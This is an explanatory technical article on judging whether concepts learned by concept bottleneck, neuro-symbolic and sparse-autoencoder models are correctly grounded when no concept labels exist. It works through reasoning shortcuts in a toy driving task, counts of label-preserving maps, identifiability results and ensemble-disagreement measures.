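# How to judge a learned concept vocabulary when no concept labels exist: ensembles, interventions and calibration

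## What a learned concept vocabulary is, and why its meaning is hard to check

A concept vocabulary is the set of concepts a machine-learning model has learned to use to describe its inputs. A model given photographs from a car's dashboard camera might describe each one by whether it contains a pedestrian, a red light or a green light, and then choose an action from that description. Researchers build such models so that a person can read, dispute and correct the description, which works only if the concept named "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians.

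A concept's grounding is the link between the concept in the model and the thing in the world it responds to. The direct way to check grounding is to compare the model's concept values with gold concepts, which are trusted concept values for each input. Natural data usually has too few gold concepts or none, so we have to use proxies, which are signs of concept quality that we can measure without gold concepts. The main proxies are agreement between separately trained models, the effect of changing a concept, and the match between confidence and correctness.

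### Vocabularies with names

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as f(g(x)), where the concept extractor g maps an input x to k concept values and the inference layer f maps those values to the label. In their knee x-ray task, g outputs ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and f uses them to predict a severity grade. In their bird task, g outputs 112 yes-or-no attributes and f uses them to pick one of 200 species. Because f receives only the concepts, a user can change one value and see the new prediction.

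Training needs inputs annotated with both concepts and labels, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do it. Independent training fits g to predict the annotated concepts and f to predict the label from the true concept values, and connects the two only at test time. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept annotations stop having any effect and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a trade-off between independent and joint training. Independent training ties concepts most closely to their human meaning, but at test time f receives noisy predictions that it never saw in training. Joint training removes that mismatch but risks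 leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself that helps predict the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was an early paper to raise this problem.

Another family of models uses named concepts but no concept annotations. An engineer writes the inference layer as a fixed set of logical rules, and the extractor learns only from labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) survey these models in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. In the probabilistic version, the extractor outputs a probability for each concept, and the probability of a label is the summed probability of every combination of concept values from which the rules yield that label. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and the extractor gives red light 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2. If the model treats the two as independent, the probability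 of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct action, without using any images marked "red light". The extractor can therefore learn any mapping that fits the labels, even though the rule names one of its outputs "red light".

### Vocabularies without names

The other main source of concepts is a network that somebody has already trained for another purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites that network's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and each feature is a candidate concept. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, set out the steps for image models. An encoder multiplies the activation vector a by a weight matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which gives a vector h of feature values. A decoder maps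 h back to a reconstruction â. Training minimises the average over inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

so the first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second rewards keeping most features at zero. The dictionary is usually larger than the layer it describes. De Santis and colleagues stay at or below four features per activation, to keep the later annotation affordable, and mention earlier work that went up to 256. They also discard "dead" features, which never fire on any training input, and features that fire so rarely that removing them costs almost nothing.

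This objective does not refer to labels or to objects in the world. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) places SAEs in a wider class of dictionary-learning methods. These methods approximate a table of activations by a product of two smaller tables, one holding the concepts and the other holding how strongly each input expresses them. K-means clustering, principal component analysis and SAEs put different constraints on those tables, so the resulting vocabulary depends on the choice of constraint as well as on the network under study.

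SAE features are named after they are learned. De Santis and colleagues show a multimodal language model ten images that activate a feature strongly and ten that do not, and ask it for a short description. Because they regard this name as "only a hypothesis" about what the feature does, they don't use the SAE features directly as a bottleneck. Instead, the language model labels each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and they train a new extractor on those labels. This partly ties the name to the concept, but it also introduces the language model's labeling mistakes.

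To check the meaning of a named concept such as "pedestrian", we test whether it responds to pedestrians. An SAE feature starts without a name, so we first test whether it responds to any one thing, and then whether the name someone later gives it fits.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a driving task in which the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Three different concept extractors would all lead to correct decisions under this rule. The first identifies both concepts correctly. The second swaps them. In the third, "red light" fires for either object and "pedestrian" never fires.

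| In the image | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor | Action, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | go |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three choose the right action in every row. The table already contains every combination of the two objects, so more data of the same kind would not separate them. The training loss would not separate them either, because swapping the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 in the calculation above still gives a 0.92 probability of stopping. A wrong grounding that still gives the right labels on the training distribution is called a reasoning shortcut. For a small task like this one, one can count the shortcuts before training anything. Models that also learn their inference layer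 can make more of these errors, since a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept.

As long as the task stays the same, the shortcut does not harm the driving. The explanations are already wrong, though, because the swapped model reports a red light when it stops for a child. A change of rule makes the error dangerous. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the extractor to an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the swapped concepts, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians on the road.

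### Why nobody simply checks

The driving task is a simplified version of a real dataset, BDD-OIA, which shows how much work concept labeling takes. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced the dataset with 22,924 five-second video clips, which crowd workers labeled using four actions and 21 explanations. The explanations can serve as concepts, and they have the same ambiguity, because *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists six reasons for stopping or slowing down, including a red light and a person.

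This annotation is generous for natural data, but it is not a reliable gold standard. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the explanations as often vague or inaccurate, and shows a scene marked "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations, which left 11,300 images across training, validation and test, about half the original number. Koh and colleagues found that the bird dataset's attributes were also noisy and replaced them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, even a crow photographed with white wings is wrongly labelled as having black ones.

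The other obstacle is the number of labels needed. Marconato and colleagues point out that ruling out every shortcut by annotation may, in the worst case, require labelled examples of all combinations of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations. Scoring a finished vocabulary takes far fewer labels, and a modest sample can be well worth collecting, but a sample drawn from ordinary driving will contain few of the rare combinations that reveal a shortcut. For SAE features, the list of concepts to annotate doesn't exist until training has finished, and a second training run may produce a different list.

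### Four things people call quality

Someone who calls a vocabulary good may mean that its concepts are correctly grounded, useful for the task, reproducible, or understandable to people. The swapped extractor shows that a vocabulary can have some of these properties without the others.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score that measures how useful a set of concepts is for predicting the right output. The score is the best accuracy above chance that a predictor could reach from the concept scores alone, divided by the original model's accuracy above chance. If the model is right 90% of the time, chance is 50% and the concepts alone support 80%, completeness is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The swapped concepts would score 1 because they determine the action completely.

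A wrong grounding may also be reproducible. For named concepts, reproducibility means that separately trained models give the same value for the same input. For SAE features, the usual term is stability, the chance that a feature reappears when training is repeated with another random seed. If something in the data makes a wrong grounding easier to learn than the right one, repeated training runs may learn the wrong one.

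The swapped "red light" concept would also be easy for people to understand. Someone shown the images on which it fires most strongly, with the name hidden, would see pedestrian after pedestrian. Yeh and colleagues report that methods for discovering concepts aim at "meaningfulness" and "coherency", for instance by requiring that a concept cover a connected patch of the image and stay close to its nearest training examples. This concept could pass both requirements, because the fault is in the rule that relies on its name. Conversely, a feature could in principle track something real that people have no word for.

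### Accuracy, entropy and calibration error

Task accuracy is the share of labels that a model gets right. Concept accuracy is the share of concept values that match the gold concepts, averaged over concepts. If the four rows of the driving table are equally common, all three extractors have a task accuracy of 100%, while their concept accuracies are 100%, 50% and 62.5%. Concept accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 5% of images contain a pedestrian, an extractor that always answers "no pedestrian" is 95% accurate on that concept. A confusion matrix, which Marconato and colleagues list alongside accuracy, would show that this extractor misses every pedestrian.

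Concept entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, of a predicted distribution over concept values:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the possible values c

For a yes-or-no concept, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to 1 bit at a probability of 0.5. The red-light probability of 0.9 above has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the pedestrian probability of 0.2 has 0.72. Entropy is easy to compute because it uses only the model's own output and needs no concept labels. For the same reason, a wrong prediction has the same entropy as a right one made with equal certainty.

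Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort N predictions into bins by confidence, where confidence is the probability that the model gave to the value it chose. For each bin b, let n(b) be the number of predictions, conf(b) their average confidence and acc(b) the share that are correct. Then

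ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins

Here is an invented case with 100 predictions of the red-light concept.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 (0.55) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (0.70) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 40 (0.80) | 0.16 | 0.080 |

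The ECE is 0.12, and most of it comes from the model's most confident predictions. A low ECE does not make a concept informative, because an extractor that always outputs 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

Filling in the "Correct" column for a concept such as "red light" requires knowing whether each image contained one, so concept-level ECE needs gold concept labels. ECE for the action needs only the action labels, which the training data already has.

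### Three proxies

**Disagreement** is the extent to which separately trained models give different concept values for the same input. It is measured by training several models to high label accuracy and comparing their extractors. Marconato and colleagues suggest averaging the extractors' predictions and taking the entropy of the average. If a correct extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.02 on some image and a swapped one gives 0.98, each prediction has an entropy of 0.14 bits, but their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit. (Two extractors that both output 0.5 would produce the same figure without disagreeing.) Disagreement measures reproducibility directly, but grounding only partly. If two models give different values for the same named concept, at least one of them is wrong, but two models that agree may share an error. SAE features have no names, so they must be matched across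 runs before they can be compared.

**Intervention** means either replacing a concept's value inside the model or editing the input. Koh and colleagues stress that they do the first, which changes the model's concept value and not the concept in reality. Replacing the value helps assess usefulness because it shows whether and how the label depends on the concept, but by itself it provides little evidence about grounding. Under the driving rule, switching "red light" from absent to present changes "go" to "stop" regardless of what "red light" responds to. Editing the input tests meaning more directly. Erasing the pedestrian from a photograph, for example, should lower the "red light" value in the swapped model. This inference depends on the quality of the edit, and Yeh and colleagues warn that perturbed inputs may no longer resemble the model's training data.

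**Confidence and calibration** are a proxy for grounding only if the model is uncertain where its concepts are wrong. Such a model would be valuable even if it could not correct them, but the swapped extractor need not behave this way. Without gold concepts, one can measure label calibration, which bears on usefulness, and concept entropy, which shows how confident the model is in its concept predictions. Suppose the swapped extractor assigns a probability of 0.98 to every concept value it chooses, and the four kinds of image are equally common. Its actions are all correct, its label ECE is about 0.02, and each concept prediction has an entropy of just 0.14 bits. Yet half of those predictions are wrong, and the concept-level ECE, which can be computed only with gold concepts, is 0.48.

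## First step: work out which errors of meaning the task allows

A concept is identifiable if every model that predicts all the labels correctly also predicts that concept correctly. This depends mostly on the task, so we can often check it before training anything. Marconato and colleagues use two rules for combining yes-or-no concepts A and B as a minimal example. The table lists the concept combinations that produce each label, with the value of A first, so 10 means A is present and B is absent.

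| Rule | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + B | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| Y = A or B | 00 | 01, 10 or 11 | never occurs | never occurs |

Under Y = 2A + B, each label comes from exactly one combination of concept values, so a model with the right label also has the right concepts. Under Y = A or B, three combinations give the label 1, so a model can swap them without mislabeling anything. The driving rule has the form "A or B", with A for a red light and B for a pedestrian.

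### Counting the maps that preserve the labels

We can count the possible errors without the images, using only the concept values they show. Let g be the true combination of concept values in an image and c the combination that the extractor outputs. A grounding is a map α that sends each g to some c. The correct grounding is the identity map, which sends every g to itself. The swapped extractor's map sends "red light only" to "pedestrian only" and vice versa.

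Let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. A map preserves the labels if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved that, in an idealised setting, these maps correspond one to one with the deterministic ways of fitting the labels perfectly. ("Deterministic" means that a given true combination always becomes the same learned combination.) Subtracting the correct map gives the number of shortcuts:

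Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, summed over all maps α that the extractor can learn

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Any result above zero means that the task allows shortcuts.

Suppose a task has two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. α could send each of the four combinations of bits to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. To preserve the labels, α must send 00 and 11 to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 to either 01 or 10. With two choices for each of four combinations, 16 maps qualify, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In one of the 15, the first learned bit is always 0 and the second is the label.

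Now suppose each bit has its own image and the same function must read both. Only four functions turn one bit into one bit: keep it, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. The two constant functions make the learned bits equal on every input, so the predicted XOR is always 0, which is wrong half the time. Keeping the bits is correct. Flipping both preserves the XOR, so the bit flip is the only shortcut left.

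When every combination occurs in training and the extractor can learn any map, the number of possible maps is a product with one factor per label. A label that M combinations produce contributes a factor of Mᴹ. For Y = 2A + B, every factor is 1, so the only possible map is the identity. For Y = A or B, the count is 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts, including the swapped and merged extractors from the driving example. Marconato and colleagues also consider a stricter rule with three concepts, where the car may go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", and the count is 7⁷ = 823,543.

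### What changes the count

The count depends on which combinations occur in training as well as on the rule. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, α can map that combination to any of the four, and the number of allowed maps rises from 27 to 36. Even Y = 2A + B then has three shortcuts, which cause errors only on the missing combination.

More varied data can also remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that adds pairs of handwritten digits, using the same function to read every digit. It trains on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The model can read 4 and 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten options, and 3 and 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives six. So 60 maps from handwritten digits to values fit the training data. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the model to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4, which leaves six maps. Adding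 5 + 3 = 8 as well leaves only the correct map.

The training objective also affects which errors are possible. A reconstruction penalty trains the model to rebuild the input from its concepts, which excludes maps that send two combinations to the same one. Under "A or B" this reduces the 27 maps to six, but the swap is still among them. Marconato and Teso (2023) already discussed the limits of reconstruction and of concept labels as remedies in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

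The last factor is the extractor's architecture, as the XOR case showed. If the "red light" output were computed only from the traffic lights and the "pedestrian" output only from the people, "A or B" would have no shortcuts. But doing this for a street photograph requires first locating the lights and the people. Marconato and colleagues note that this takes either bounding boxes, which datasets seldom include, or an object detector, which makes errors.

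### When zero shortcuts guarantees correct concepts

The formula leaves out models that mix several maps. A model might, for example, assign probability 0.7 to the correct combination and 0.3 to the swapped one, with both implying "stop". Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that mixtures need no separate treatment if the count is zero. In that case, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has correct concepts. (When the model also learns its rule, "correct" allows for some harmless renaming, described below.) The theorem assumes unlimited data, and it has four further conditions:

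- The label depends on the image only through the listed concepts, and the model's rule is the true one. Real drivers also stop for cyclists, barriers and many other things that a short vocabulary leaves out.
- Each image determines its concept values. On a real street, a van may hide a pedestrian, or a traffic light may be too far away to read.
- Each combination of concept values determines one label. Two drivers in the same situation may act differently, and so may two annotators.
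- Hedging between combinations that imply different labels must never pay. If a model gives probability 0.5 each to the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), probabilistic logic gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, so neither reaches 1. This condition is about the inference layer, so natural images do not affect it.

Marconato and colleagues think BDD-OIA meets the conditions that images determine concepts and concepts determine labels. This is reasonable for the simplified version of the task but harder to accept for the real dataset, whose annotations are unreliable. The count also treats all images with the same contents alike, whereas a real extractor might recognise pedestrians by day and mistake them for red lights at night, which would still preserve the labels.

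Because of these failures, a count of zero on natural images is encouraging but no longer a guarantee, though a positive count is still a good reason to distrust the concepts. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that if concepts do not determine the label, the best-fitting models may include, or even consist only of, mixtures that no combination of deterministic maps can produce.

### How wrong the concepts can be

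The survey by Marconato and colleagues includes a second result, from statistical learning theory, about how bad the concepts can get. It uses knowledge complexity, which is the number of concept combinations that the rule excludes for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. The highest possible value is the number of combinations minus one, and a rule reaches it only if every label in the data is consistent with only one combination. With four equally common combinations, Y = 2A + B has a knowledge complexity of 3, the maximum. XOR has 2. "A or B" has 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, because "go" excludes three combinations and "stop" excludes only one.

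If knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can learn any map, the extractor can have zero label risk and arbitrarily large concept risk. Risk is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose an image contains only a red light, and the extractor gives probability 0.98 to "pedestrian only" and 0.02 to the truth. Both imply "stop", so the label loss is zero, while the concept loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9. If the probability of the truth falls to one in a million, the concept loss rises to 13.8 and the label loss is still zero. Concept risk has no upper limit because the model can become ever more confident in the wrong concepts, even though the share of wrong concepts can't exceed 100%.

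Restricting the extractor can restore a bound on concept error. One such restriction is to use the same function for each of k separate inputs, as in the digit tasks. The test is then whether putting the same concept value in all k positions always gives a different label for each value. Addition passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums, while XOR fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. For rules that pass, the concept error rate is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error rate, as the label error approaches zero. With two digits and a label error of 1%, this gives 10% times some constant, so even for rules that pass, the guarantee for concepts is much looser than the accuracy on labels.

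Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether models learn the shortcuts that the theory allows. They gave the true rule to DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural extractor with probabilistic logic, and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect model. When the task was to add two digits, which allows no shortcuts, the F1 was 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. When the task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, the label score was 0.99 but the concept score fell to 0.43. On a third task, with rendered scenes of simple objects, the scores were 0.99 for labels and 0.25 for concepts. The first two tasks use the same kind of handwritten digits, so the change of rule probably explains the drop between them. These are small artificial tasks, though, and we can't infer from the number of shortcuts a task allows how likely training is to end in one.

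### Tools for tasks too large to count by hand

With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations, and the number of maps is 2ᵏ raised to the power 2ᵏ. Two concepts give 256 maps and three give about 16.8 million, so enumerating them soon becomes impractical.

A tool called countrss, which Marconato and colleagues describe, turns the problem into logic. It represents each map as a grid of zeros and ones that shows which true value goes with which learned value. It then writes a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the grids that preserve the labels, and passes the formula to a program that estimates the number of solutions. The estimate falls within a chosen margin of error with a chosen probability. The user has to supply:

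- the concepts and their possible values
- the rule, in logical form
- the combinations of concept values that occur in training
- any concept labels that already exist

The third item is hard to specify, because without gold concepts nobody knows exactly which combinations occur. One can assume that they all do. Extra combinations can only remove shortcuts, so this assumption gives the lowest possible count. A positive count is therefore reliable, but shortcuts may exist even when the count is zero. countrss also assumes that the extractor processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. A network that processes a whole street scene at once may have more shortcuts than countrss finds.

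Another approach is to check only whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver can list every solution. The procedure takes the network's outputs, the available concept names, the task's constraints on matching outputs to names, and the intended matching. It then checks whether the intended matching is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

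In their opening example, a network has four outputs meant to stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training task requires only that the outputs for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the outputs for 1 and 2 do too. Eight one-to-one matchings satisfy this, of which one is correct and seven are shortcuts. Fixing the output for 1 by hand leaves two matchings, and fixing the output for 0 as well leaves one. Two labels are enough here because each label rules out several matchings at once. In less favorable tasks, every output on which the valid matchings differ may need a label.

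Checking only one-to-one matchings can miss wrong solutions that a network could learn. Takemura and colleagues also describe a task with digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If every output must mean a different digit, only the correct matching works. If outputs may share a digit, there are two more solutions, in which the outputs for 2, 3 and 4 mean 3, 2 and 3, or 4, 1 and 2, respectively. The procedure supports both checks, but the one that allows sharing is safer because a network does not have to use every digit.

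Takemura and colleagues prove that a task free of shortcuts can't let any two concepts trade places, but they also show that ruling out these swaps isn't enough. For example, a task might require only that each of three outputs be one more than the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but shifting all three by one doesn't. The researchers also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to verify once a solver has found it, but no known method quickly proves in every case that a task has none.

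Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, instead compute the symmetries of the rule with graph-symmetry software. They treat a combination of concept values as identifiable if no symmetry moves it. This test covers only reversible relabelings. In the XOR task, only four of the 16 label-preserving maps are reversible, and the other 12 merge combinations that should stay separate.

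All of these tools need an explicit rule. Takemura and colleagues exclude representations that a network learns end to end without one, so the tools don't apply to an SAE dictionary on its own. When someone trains a concept bottleneck model on an unnamed vocabulary, the label task constrains the concepts, but the model usually learns its rule too.

### When the model learns the rule as well

A joint reasoning shortcut is a combination of learned concepts and a learned rule that gives the right training labels but does not have the intended meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues still count the meaning as intended if the model puts the concepts in a different order or reversibly recodes the values of any single concept, for example by using 1 for "absent" and 0 for "present", as long as its rule undoes these changes. Any other combination that fits the labels perfectly is a joint shortcut.

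Applying their formula to the small rules above, with all four combinations in training and no restriction on the extractor, gives the following counts.

| True rule | Shortcuts if the rule is fixed | Joint shortcuts if the model learns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + B | 0 | 16 |
| XOR | 15 | 160 |
| Y = A or B | 26 | 208 |

In the first row, the model must learn the correct concepts if the rule Y = 2A + B is fixed, but not if the rule is learned. It could learn A as its first concept and "exactly one of A and B" as its second. These still distinguish all four combinations of A and B, so a learned rule can map them to the correct labels. For the odd-or-even task with digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

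They also tested the effect on new data by training a concept bottleneck model to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd, leaving out all pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit. One joint shortcut is to replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second from the first. This works for every training pair but fails for every missing pair. With no supervision of the concepts or the rule, the model's label F1 was 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on missing pairs. Full concept labels raised the F1 on missing pairs only to 0.40, and adding direct supervision of the rule raised it to 0.97. A model can therefore learn the right concepts from labels and still learn the wrong rule.

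Many of the shortcuts in these experiments involved concept collapse, in which the extractor gives several true concept values the same learned value. Collapse equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of true values and p is the number of different values the extractor uses. The merged driving extractor uses two of four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped extractor uses all four, so its collapse is 0 even though its concepts are wrong. Low collapse therefore does not imply correct concepts. In the full odd-or-even task, two of the systems that learned their own rule had a collapse of 0.80, which is what a model would score if it used only two of the ten digits, one for odd and one for even.

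Computing collapse properly requires gold labels because m depends on which true values occur, but p depends only on the model's outputs. If a digit task should involve all ten digits and the extractor only ever outputs two, we can tell without concept labels that something is wrong.

### Why renaming repairs so little

When learned concepts have no reliable names, researchers often name them afterwards. They collect gold concepts for a sample of inputs and match each learned concept to the gold concept it tracks most closely. Bortolotti and colleagues do this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

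Exchanging the names of the swapped driving extractor's two outputs corrects both, because its "red light" output tracks pedestrians perfectly and its "pedestrian" output tracks red lights. Reversible recoding is also harmless. If a digit extractor calls every 4 an 8 and every 8 a 4, a lookup table can correct the labels.

Renaming can't fix the merged extractor, because it gives the same output for a red light and for a pedestrian. Renaming also fails for the learned concept "exactly one of A and B", but for a different reason. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, this concept has zero correlation with either, so neither name fits. Together with A it still determines B, but recovering B that way means combining two learned concepts, which is more than renaming. A matching algorithm returns its best match in both cases, so it is worth checking how good the match is before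 adopting the name.

### Listing what the task can and cannot fix

This step produces a list of which concept values the labels fix and which they leave open. For each combination that occurs in training, the labels fix a concept's value if no label-preserving map changes it. Every model that fits the labels perfectly then gets that value right. On larger tasks, a solver can search for one map that changes the value instead of listing every map.

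Extra tasks can move values from "open" to "fixed". If a model uses the same concepts for several tasks, α must preserve the labels of all of them. Suppose the driving model also learns an emergency rule, under which it may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, and all four kinds of image occur under both rules. The number of label-preserving maps then falls from 27 to four.

| In the image | Stop rule only | Stop rule and emergency rule |
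|---|---|---|
| Neither | both concepts fixed | both concepts fixed |
| Red light only | both open | both fixed |
| Pedestrian only | both open | pedestrian fixed, red light open |
| Both | both open | pedestrian fixed, red light open |

With the stop rule alone, high label accuracy is evidence about the concepts only in images where the car may go. With both rules, "pedestrian" is identifiable in every image, but "red light" is identifiable only when nobody is on the road. That may be acceptable for this car, since it has to stop for the pedestrian anyway, but not for a system that uses the "red light" output to report traffic violations.

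The open entries also show where a few concept labels would help most. Under the stop rule alone, labeling images that contain only a red light reduces the 27 maps to nine. Also labeling images that contain only a pedestrian leaves three, which differ only on images that contain both.

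## Train several models and measure where their concepts disagree

When the action labels are consistent with more than one value for a concept, a single trained model shows only one of those values, usually with high confidence. Training several models may reveal the others. If the models all choose the right action but disagree about the concept, the disagreement reveals a shortcut without requiring any concept labels.

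### The procedure for named concepts

1. Train several models on the same data with the same rule, each from a different random starting point, and discard any that do not reach high label accuracy.
2. Run the remaining models on the same held-out inputs and record the probability that each model gives to each concept.
3. For each input and each concept, average these probabilities over the models.
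4. Compute the entropy of each average.

Two models are enough for the driving example in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024). Both recognise green lights and always choose the right action. Like the merged extractor in the earlier driving table, Model A reports either a red light or a pedestrian as a red light. Model B reports either one as a pedestrian.

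| In the image | Model A | Model B | Average for red light, pedestrian, green light | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian only | red light | pedestrian | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Red light and pedestrian | red light | pedestrian | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Green light only | green light | green light | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

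The entropy is 1 bit for "red light", 1 bit for "pedestrian" and 0 for "green light", so the first two concepts are suspect. It doesn't show which model is right. A is right in the first row and B in the second, but a correct extractor paired with a swapped one would give the same averages in those rows.

Reporting the entropy separately for each label is better than averaging it over the whole dataset. If 80 of 100 frames contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the average entropy of "red light" is only 0.2 bits, even though the models disagree on every frame where the car must stop.

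The procedure assumes that "red light" is the same output in every model, which a fixed rule guarantees. If each model learns its own rule, two models may disagree only because one of them codes "present" as 0, so we have to match their concepts before comparing them, as we do for the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Disagreement and indecision

Undecided models can produce the same average as opposed ones, but only opposed models have learned different concepts. To separate the two cases, let pᵢ be the prediction of model i and p̄ the average over K models. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

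H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/K) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the members' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far model i's distribution pᵢ is from the average p̄. It equals Σ pᵢ(c) log₂(pᵢ(c) / p̄(c)), summed over the concept's values c. If a model gives probability 1 to a value and the average gives it 0.5, the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

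| Two models' probabilities for "red light" | Average | Total entropy | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The first two rows have the same total, so the total alone can't distinguish them. The last row has a milder version of this problem. Its total is high, at 0.81 bits, but nearly all of that comes from one model's uncertainty, and both models give "present" a probability above one half.

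With more than two models, the disagreement also depends on how many models fall on each side. If five models each assign a probability of 0 or 1 to a yes-or-no concept, the disagreement is 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split and 0.72 bits for a four-to-one split, so a single model that differs from the rest is still easy to notice.

### Disagreement exposes shortcuts, but agreement does not exclude them

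Marconato and colleagues consider models that fit the labels perfectly, again assuming that images determine concepts and concepts determine labels. They prove that if every label-preserving map sends a combination of concept values to itself, every mixture of these models has zero entropy on that combination. They also prove that if the maps send it to n different combinations, some mixture reaches an entropy of log₂ n bits. Under the stop rule, the maps can send the combination for an image with only a red light to any of three combinations, so the entropy over the whole combination is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

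The second statement guarantees only that *some* mixture has high entropy. A mixture in which every model has learned the same shortcut has none. Disagreement between perfectly fitted models therefore proves that the task allows a shortcut, because they would have to agree if it didn't. If they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong in the same way.

A shortcut can go unnoticed when every run learns the same grounding. Suppose a task allows two groundings and each training run independently ends in one of them, the first with probability q. The probability that n runs all agree is then qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. If the two groundings are equally likely, five runs all agree 6% of the time. If each run has a 95% chance of ending in one particular grounding, five runs all agree 77% of the time, whether or not that grounding is the right one. The second case is probably closer to practice, because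 models trained on the same images with similar networks will often be biased towards the same grounding.

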